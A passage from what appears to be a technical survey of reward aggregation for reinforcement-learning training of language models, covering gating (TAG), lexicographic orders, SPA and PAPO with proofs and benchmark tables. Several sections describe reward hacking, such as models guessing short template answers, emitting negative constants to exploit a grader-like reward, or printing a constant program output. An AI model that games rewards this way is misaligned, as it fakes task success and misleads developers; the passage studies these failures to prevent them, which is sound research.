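- auxiliary-favouring: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10
- primary-favouring: 0.1 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.01

Suppose the developer's true goal gives the primary reward a weight of 0.9 and the auxiliary reward 0.1. The true averages are then

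- auxiliary-favouring: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19
- primary-favouring: 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.83.

The sum favours the auxiliary-favouring action by only 0.09, even though that action is much worse. This gap is the chance that the primary-favouring action earns nothing, so the auxiliary-favouring action leads only because it is more reliable. Whether this is hacking depends on the true goal. With these numbers, the primary-favouring action is better only if the primary reward deserves more than about 53% of the weight.

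Theorem 1 covers any symmetric aggregation rule f, meaning one that pays the same for either reward alone, less for neither, and at least as much for both:

f(1, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) > f(0, 0).

If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update leads to the auxiliary-favouring action from any starting policy that gives every action some probability:

π(auxiliary-favouring action) → 1 as the number of updates grows.

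In the proof, the two actions earn both rewards equally often. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action always earns one reward, while the primary-favouring action sometimes earns none. A higher reward never lowers a response's GRPO advantage, so the auxiliary-favouring action has the higher average advantage throughout training. The primary-favouring action can still become more likely at first if it is much more common, but the auxiliary-favouring action eventually displaces it.

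These dynamics are idealised, with a single prompt, the average update in place of each random one, and no KL penalty. The theorem also doesn't give the number of updates the takeover requires. In the example, a policy that starts with 5% auxiliary-favouring and 45% primary-favouring responses needs about 10,000 updates to become 99% auxiliary-favouring, or about a million with other settings. The theorem therefore predicts the eventual outcome of training, but not whether a run of 500 steps will fail.

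### The minimum and the product

The minimum and the product are zero when only one of the two rewards is earned, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. When each reward is 1 or 0, they give the same result. Both actions then earn 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise, so the combined reward doesn't distinguish the actions. Whichever action is more common at the start takes over, by the argument Li and colleagues use for ties. If η is zero, neither action earns any reward and the policy learns nothing.

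In real training, a bare guess may be both correct and short more often than a full solution, which may run past the length limit. Taking the minimum of the two rewards would then favour guessing.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG) gives credit for the auxiliary reward A only when a response also earns the primary reward P:

R = P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ).

The main experiments use λ = 1, so a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example, the action that favours the auxiliary reward now has an average reward of 0.10, and the action that favours the primary reward has an average of 0.505. A second theorem shows that GRPO's average update then leads to the primary-favouring action whenever η is below 1 and ρ is above zero.

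Liu and colleagues used the same gate before TAG, adding a length reward that only correct answers could earn. With equal weights, their totals are 0, 1 and 2, which GRPO treats the same as TAG's 0, 0.5 and 1.

TAG adds a procedure for choosing the primary reward, or anchor. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps. The anchor is the reward whose copy moves least. The main training then starts from the original model.

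Each copy writes responses, and its movement is how much more probable the tokens in those responses are under the copy than under the starting model, averaged on a log scale. A new trick, such as giving the same answer to every question, produces a large value because the starting model almost never did it. Measuring on the starting model's responses can miss the trick because they don't contain it. For Qwen3-4B, measuring that way would have led to choosing brevity over correctness.

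### When the election could choose wrongly

A reward isn't important just because it moves the policy only a little. In the three-action model, a fully trained copy has moved by −log of its action's starting probability. If the auxiliary-favouring action starts at 30% and the primary-favouring action at 5%, the distances are 1.2 and 3.0, and the election picks the auxiliary reward because its copy moved less. A reward for polite wording might beat one for solving hard problems for the same reason.

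Training on a reward can change a model a lot even if the model already earns that reward often. In one programming test, 64% of the programs Qwen3-1.7B wrote before training finished within 3 milliseconds, yet training on a reward for doing so moved the model 16 times as far as training on correctness. This may be because the model settled on a particular kind of fast program that had been rare.

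A reward that gives every response the same score would also win, because its copy doesn't move at all.

The result can also depend on whether the distance is divided by the number of tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B, the brevity copy moved 3.47 per token and the correctness copy moved 0.29. If their responses were about as long as in the main runs (9 tokens for brevity and 328 for correctness), the distances per response would be roughly 31 and 95, and brevity would become the anchor.

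Correctness won the election in every reported setting, and a developer would have chosen it anyway. Most developers know which reward matters most, so the gate is probably the more useful half of the method.

### Results in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. In one set of runs, the auxiliary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it was for giving a negative final answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers are negative, so this reward imitates a flaw in a grader. The table shows pass@4, the percentage of about 1,500 test problems that at least one of four responses solved.

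| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B | Negative, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Plain sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Normalised separately | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Constrained | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| TAG | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

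With the brevity reward, TAG made Qwen3-4B's responses 44% shorter than correctness-only training did, but lowered pass@4 by about 5 points. The smaller model's responses became 33% shorter.

Under the plain sum, responses shrank to nine tokens, an answer template filled in with a guessed number. In the negative-answer runs, the smaller model wrote a sentence that resembled reasoning and then gave a negative constant. The guesses were still correct more often than the untrained Qwen3-4B, which scored 7.6%. However, the untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens and the limit was 512, so many were probably cut off. Correctness-only training is therefore the fairer comparison.

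Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does before its batch step, didn't prevent the collapse. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent it either, and a strong one stopped the models from learning much.

In the brevity runs, the minimum did poorly even at producing answers that are both correct and short, the only answers it rewards. Qwen3-4B wrote such answers 20.5% of the time when trained on the minimum and 33.2% when trained with TAG. The untrained model wrote them only 0.3% of the time, so guessing was probably the quickest way to earn the reward, and the policy then stopped exploring anything better. With the negative-answer reward, the minimum can be above zero only on problems whose correct answer is negative. On other problems, every response gets zero, so nothing discourages a negative answer.

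The constrained run maximised correctness while requiring at least half the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. That is a strange requirement for negative answers, since it forces many responses to be wrong. Once more than half the responses met the requirement, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. The policy still didn't recover, presumably because it no longer wrote full solutions that the reward could reinforce. A constraint that protected correctness might have worked better, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

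### Why a smaller weight only delays the collapse

Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for Qwen3-1.7B in the negative-answer task. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% accuracy. TAG and correctness-only training both reached 31% accuracy.

The cause is the cancellation that *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes. On hard prompts, where no response in a group is correct, the auxiliary reward's weight cancels out, so GRPO reinforces the auxiliary behaviour at full strength however small that weight is.

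In the two-reward model with no compatibility, the primary-favouring action wins at ρ = 0.7 if the auxiliary weight is less than 0.88 times the primary weight. At ρ = 0.3, the limit drops to 0.21 if the policy starts out mostly choosing the primary-favouring action. If it starts out mostly choosing the auxiliary-favouring action, even a ratio of 0.001 is too high. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe for some prompts can be unsafe for others.

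Qwen3-4B with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 was an exception, keeping almost all its accuracy in the negative-answer task for the full 500 steps. But a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the plain sum matched correctness-only training for most of its run before its accuracy fell to 4.4%, so good results partway through training are weak evidence that a weight is safe.

Liu and colleagues had found something similar with a looser limit of 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

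### Programming and other models

In the programming runs, the primary reward was for passing every test and the auxiliary reward for running in under 60 milliseconds. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on the plain sum of the two, its pass@4 fell from 17.6% to 9.6%. On one problem, its program printed a constant without reading the input. TAG raised pass@4 to 35.5%, slightly above the 32.5% from correctness-only training. On the same problem, the model trained with TAG replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

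For Qwen3-4B, the plain sum looks better when correctness and speed are judged together. It produced programs that were both correct and faster than the human reference solution 20.1% of the time, close to TAG's 21.5% and above the 16.4% from correctness-only training. However, it solved far fewer problems overall, with a pass@4 of 35.0% compared with TAG's 59.5%.

When the auxiliary reward required answers under 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B didn't collapse under the plain sum, because it learned to reason within the limit. Its accuracy stayed between 55% and 62%. TAG reached 62.7%, well below the 76.6% from correctness-only training. The gate prevents the model from earning credit for guessing, but short solutions are still less reliable than long ones.

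### What a gate leaves unsolved

A model can learn to give short wrong answers even when only correct answers are rewarded for brevity. After TAG training with the brevity reward, 38.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short and wrong. Before training, only 2.4% of its responses were short, whether correct or not. The model may have learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then done the same on problems that needed more work.

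A gate can also make correct answers less likely. Suppose a group contains three short correct answers, three long correct answers and two wrong ones. TAG's rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 average 0.5625, which gives these advantages:

short correct +1.12, long correct −0.16, wrong −1.44.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, describes a reward that gave correct answers 1 if they were no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 otherwise. When half the correct answers earn the full 1, the longer ones get a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the group is correct. The report attributes a decline in the reasoning model to the negative advantages this gave valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. The developers later removed the negative advantage for long correct answers but didn't retrain that model with the change.

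Accuracy can still collapse with longer training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, gave Qwen3-1.7B a brevity bonus only for correct answers and trained it for 1,200 steps. In one run, accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 88.8% to 84.4% while responses became 59% shorter. In another run with the same reward, accuracy fell to 59.6%. When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies that difference.

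Three further runs also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, and all three collapsed, even with a weight of 0.01. Lee and colleagues describe this term as a penalty on length, but their formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, so it is unclear why the term did harm. Li and colleagues' 200-token threshold is a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' argument that a fixed length threshold is stable because the reward doesn't change gradually with length.

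Finally, a gate needs some correct answers to work. In *What Broke & Why*, giving secondary rewards only for success stopped the reward hacking, partly because the answer score gave partial credit and often opened the gate. For tasks where almost every response scores zero, the account recommends supervised training first, partial credit, or starting with easier problems. Li and colleagues' results on a weak model also show that a gate may add little when success is rare. Llama-3.2-3B solved about 6% of the hard problems before training. After training with the brevity reward, it solved 17.9% with TAG and 17.2% with the plain sum, although the plain-sum model had learned to write answers of about eight tokens.

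## Priority orders: lexicographic aggregation

Trust-Anchored Gating puts one reward ahead of another. A lexicographic order does this for a list of scores, using each score only to break ties on the scores above it. Unlike a veto gate, which gives every failing response the same reward, it still ranks failing responses.

### Ordering responses and ordering policies

With yes-or-no verdicts, a weighted sum can reproduce the lexicographic order exactly. Suppose three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A response that follows only rule 1 earns 4, and one that follows only rules 2 and 3 earns 3. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so the eight possible sets of verdicts earn rewards from 0 to 7 in that order. Longer lists need extreme weights. With Sparrow's 23 rules, the first weight would be about 4.2 million times the last.

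A lexicographic order can also rank policies. One policy beats another if it follows rule 1 more often, or if they follow rule 1 equally often and it follows rule 2 more often, and so on. Weights that order responses correctly can still order policies wrongly, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose one policy follows rule 1 with probability 0.6 and always follows rule 2, while another always follows rule 1 and never follows rule 2. Both always break rule 3. Their average rewards are

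- first policy: 0.6 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4.4
- second policy: 1 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 4.0.

The second policy should win because it is better on rule 1, but training favours the first. Raising rule 1's weight to 10 corrects this comparison, since the first policy then averages 8 and the second 10. But with the same weights, a policy that always follows rule 2 and follows rule 1 90% of the time would average 11. Whatever the weight, a policy that breaks rule 1 rarely enough can still win by following rule 2.

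### Continuous scores

If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no function can turn them into a single number that preserves the lexicographic order, a result associated with the economist Gérard Debreu's 1954 work. Suppose such a function f existed for two scores. For each first score, f would give a higher number when the second score is 1 than when it is 0, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different first scores can't overlap, and every gap contains a fraction, so each first score would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so f can't exist.

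This is less of an obstacle in practice. If a judge rounds its scores to two decimal places, any weight above 100 on the first of two scores reproduces the lexicographic order. GRPO also requires only a ranking within each group, and any finite group can be ranked.

The bigger problem is that finely graded scores almost never tie. One remedy is a threshold above which all scores count as equal. The table applies such a threshold to the four responses from the first comparison, giving priority to rule A, then rule B, then preference.

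| Order | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict | Y, W, X, Z |
| Thresholds of 0.6 on A and B | X, Y, W, Z |
| Thresholds of 0.5 on A and B | Z, X, Y, W |

W, X and Y tie on rule A when the thresholds are 0.6. W then loses on rule B because it scores 0.2, and X beats Y on preference.

The alternative is slack, which treats scores as equal if they are close enough. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a journey. A threshold requires arriving within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible.

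Applying slack to each pair of responses separately can produce cycles. Suppose the slack on safety is 0.1, and three responses score 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64 for safety and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for helpfulness. The second beats the first and the third beats the second on helpfulness, but the first beats the third on safety. Measuring slack from the safest response in the group avoids the cycle. Only the first two responses are within 0.1 of the highest safety score, and the second wins because it is more helpful.

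### Learning a strict order over policies

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed two kinds of algorithm that aim to find the policies that score best on the first reward, and among those, the ones that score best on the second, and so on.

In the first kind, the agent estimates how much of each reward every action will eventually bring. It discards actions whose estimate for the first reward is more than a tolerance τ below the best. It then repeats this for the second reward with the remaining actions, and continues down the list.

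The researchers prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, there are finitely many situations and actions, the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. Developers generally can't know that difference in advance. With any positive τ, the eventual loss on each of the first two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This limit can be loose; it is 1 when τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

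The second kind is closer to how developers train language models. It improves the first reward, then improves the second while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level it reached. Multipliers enforce these limits, as in constrained training, but developers don't have to choose the limits. Later rewards use smaller learning rates, so all the stages can run together. Each update follows a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method inherits the convergence guarantee of the single-reward algorithm it builds on. For PPO, that guarantee requires two-layer neural networks and several other conditions.

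They compared their algorithms with constrained methods on three simple control tasks, with safety as the first objective:

- In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, all the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. The two that adjust a policy directly reduced the safety cost more aggressively and earned less reward.
- In a grid with unsafe squares, the algorithm based on estimating action values was the safest of all, but it earned no reward. The other two earned the most reward, with safety similar to that of two of the constrained methods.
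- At a busy road junction, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, though they did get better at reaching the destination.

The paper describes the result at the junction as failing gracefully, since the agent improved the second objective when it couldn't improve the first. That may be reasonable when the task is to reach a destination, but a language model could learn to write shorter wrong answers through a similar effect.

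### Thresholds in tasks with several steps

Thresholds can cause problems when a task takes several steps. Tercan and Prabhu studied thresholded Q-learning, which extends a standard method of estimating action values. In their example, an agent's first priority is to reach a goal in a maze, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. It earns the reward for the first priority only when it reaches the goal.

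With discounting and a threshold equal to the full goal reward, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold. Everywhere else the agent is still below it, so it pursues the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, an action that leads away from the goal has the same value as one that leads towards it, because the agent could still return later. Every action then meets the threshold, and the agent may never go to the goal. Earlier work had found that the method doesn't count reward already received, so it also fails when the agent earns the first reward along the way.

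Tercan and Prabhu propose a method that adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective still below its threshold, and changes the direction of each update to avoid lowering higher-priority objectives. In a maze experiment, seven of ten runs found a policy that succeeded 90% of the time when avoiding bad tiles was the top priority, compared with four of ten when reaching the goal was.

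The maze problem could arise in a long conversation or a task with many tool calls, where a response may be acceptable only because of what the model does later, but it doesn't arise when a model writes one response and receives its scores immediately.

### SPA: harmlessness before helpfulness

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) applied a lexicographic order to preference pairs instead of rewards. A language model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness. It then uses these scores to write an improved response. The method keeps a prompt only if the improved response beats all the others on both scores and the prompt's scores don't vary too much.

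In each pair, the preferred response is the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if the two tie on harmlessness. The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization. Because the scores are whole numbers, ties are common enough for helpfulness to matter.

The table shows the average scores GPT-4o gave Llama-3.1-8B on 500 test prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The weighted sums used the same two scores to build pairs.

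| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA has the best results here, but the lexicographic order probably isn't the reason. With scores from 1 to 10, weights of 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness rank every pair the same way as that order, except that they produce a tie when one response is one point more harmless and nine points less helpful. Yet SPA's model scores almost a point higher on helpfulness than the model trained with these weights. SPA's improved responses are a more likely cause, since the weighted-sum pairs appear to use only the original responses.

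The training loss also weakens the priority because it weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' total scores. If one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6, both total 13 and the pair has no influence. Pairs that include the improved response involve no conflict, because that response is better on both scores.

Helpfulness didn't improve in every test. When Huang and colleagues used WildGuard, another safety dataset, to test the model trained on SafeRLHF prompts, its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

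### Correctness first, then length

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., January 2026) uses a lexicographic order to rank the responses in each GRPO group. Correct answers rank above wrong ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones rank higher, with lengths grouped into bins of 2,048 tokens. A reward model's ranking breaks the remaining ties. Length doesn't affect the order of wrong answers.

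The reward for a response of rank r is

R = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(r_max/r − 1),

where correctness is 1 or 0, r_max is the lowest rank, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The bonus for rank can't exceed 0.1, so every correct answer earns more than every wrong one.

The researchers also limit the advantages so that a correct answer can't receive less than −0.001 and a wrong answer can't receive more than +0.001. This prevents GRPO from strongly discouraging a long correct answer because the rest of its group did better, or strongly reinforcing the best answer in a group of eight wrong ones.

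In tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 47.1% with the full ranking and 45.7% without the correctness step. Without the length step, accuracy was 47.2% and responses were about 5% longer. The correctness step therefore seems more useful, though these differences are small.

### PAPO: shrinking the auxiliary advantage

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, enforce priority among advantages instead of rewards. Their method, PAPO, was published in October 2026. It first normalises the primary and auxiliary rewards separately, giving each response a primary advantage P and an auxiliary advantage Q. If these have the same sign, or if P is zero, the combined advantage is P + αQ, where α sets the strength of the auxiliary reward. If their signs differ, it is

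A = P × [1 − tanh(α|Q|/|P|)].

(The original adds a tiny constant to |P|.) The factor in brackets is always positive, so the auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one but never reverse it. With P = 0.5, Q = −1.5 and α = 1, the sum is −1.0, while PAPO gives 0.5 × (1 − tanh 3), or about +0.002. When the conflict is weak, PAPO stays close to the sum. For example, with P = 1.5 and Q = −0.5, PAPO gives 1.02 and the sum is 1.

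This guarantees that a response with a positive primary advantage ranks above one with a negative primary advantage. If the primary reward is 1 or 0, correct answers always rank above wrong ones. If it can take more than two values, the auxiliary reward can still reorder two responses that are both above average.

PAPO then normalises the combined advantages again, which preserves the order but can change the signs. Suppose a group contains one long correct answer, one short wrong answer and two long wrong answers. The final advantages are:

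| Method | Long correct | Short wrong | Each long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Gate on correctness | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| PAPO, α = 1 | +1.51 | +0.29 | −0.90 |

Unlike the sum, PAPO ranks the correct answer first, but it still makes the short wrong answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that signs can change and argue that preserving the order is what matters. In this example, though, GRPO would reinforce a wrong answer only because of the length reward.

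If every answer in a group is wrong, P is zero for all of them and the auxiliary advantage counts in full. This could cause the problem that Li and colleagues found with weighted sums on hard prompts. The researchers filtered out groups without useful variation in reward, but this prevents the problem only if the filter ignores differences in length.

### PAPO's results

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with correctness as the primary reward and a limit of 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The model always chose the most probable next token for the first two columns and sampled its answers at random for the last two.

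| Training | Accuracy | Within limit | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO, plain sum | 43.6% | 76.9% | 50.1% | 95.1% |
| PAPO with PPO | 56.6% | 80.3% | 59.1% | 83.4% |

PAPO was more accurate in both tests. It met the length limit more often in the first test but less often when answers were sampled, so it seems to give up some brevity for correctness, as intended.

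On a tool-use benchmark, PAPO with GRPO reached 89.9% accuracy and the plain sum reached 87.7%, both with an average of 0.33 tool calls per question. GDPO averaged fewer calls, at 0.25, but its accuracy was lower, at 86.9%.

With PPO, PAPO combines the advantages separately for each token, and the network that predicts future reward has two outputs, one for each reward. In a separate comparison, adding the second output raised mathematics accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding PAPO's formula raised it to 61.1%, so most of the gain came from the formula.

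None of these comparisons tests PAPO against a hard gate. The paper calls GDPO a gating method, but the version it used still rewards short wrong answers. It is therefore unclear whether PAPO gains anything from distinguishing further among failing responses.

They could even do harm when safety is the primary reward and helpfulness the auxiliary one, a setting the researchers also tested. If two unsafe responses both have a safety advantage of −0.5, but one has a helpfulness advantage of +1.5 and the other −1.5, PAPO gives them combined advantages of about −0.002 and −2.0 before the final normalisation. The more helpful unsafe response therefore gets almost no penalty. A gate would avoid this incentive, though PAPO still had the best safety results among the methods compared on two image-and-text models.

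### The cost of strict priority

Under a strict order, the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of helpfulness. A response that scores 0.951 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness beats one that scores 0.950 and 0.9. The agent that stayed safest on the grid but earned no reward is an extreme example. Huang and colleagues reply that in high-stakes conversations even a slight loss of harmlessness may be unacceptable. That is a good reason to put safety first, but a difference of 0.001 is more likely to be noise in the judge's scores than a real difference in safety.

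Thresholds reduce this problem. With a safety threshold of 0.9, both responses are safe enough, so the more helpful one wins. But below the threshold, a response with a safety score of 0.899 still beats one with 0.898, however unhelpful it is. Above the threshold, a tiny gain in helpfulness outweighs a large gain in safety, so a response with scores of 0.90 for safety and 0.51 for helpfulness beats one with 0.99 and 0.50.

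Measuring slack from the safest response in a group directly limits how much safety can be lost. With a slack of 0.02, the chosen response can be at most 0.02 less safe. But a much more helpful response is still rejected if it is 0.021 less safe. Strict priority is therefore easiest to justify for a reliable yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, because there are no tiny gains to pursue.
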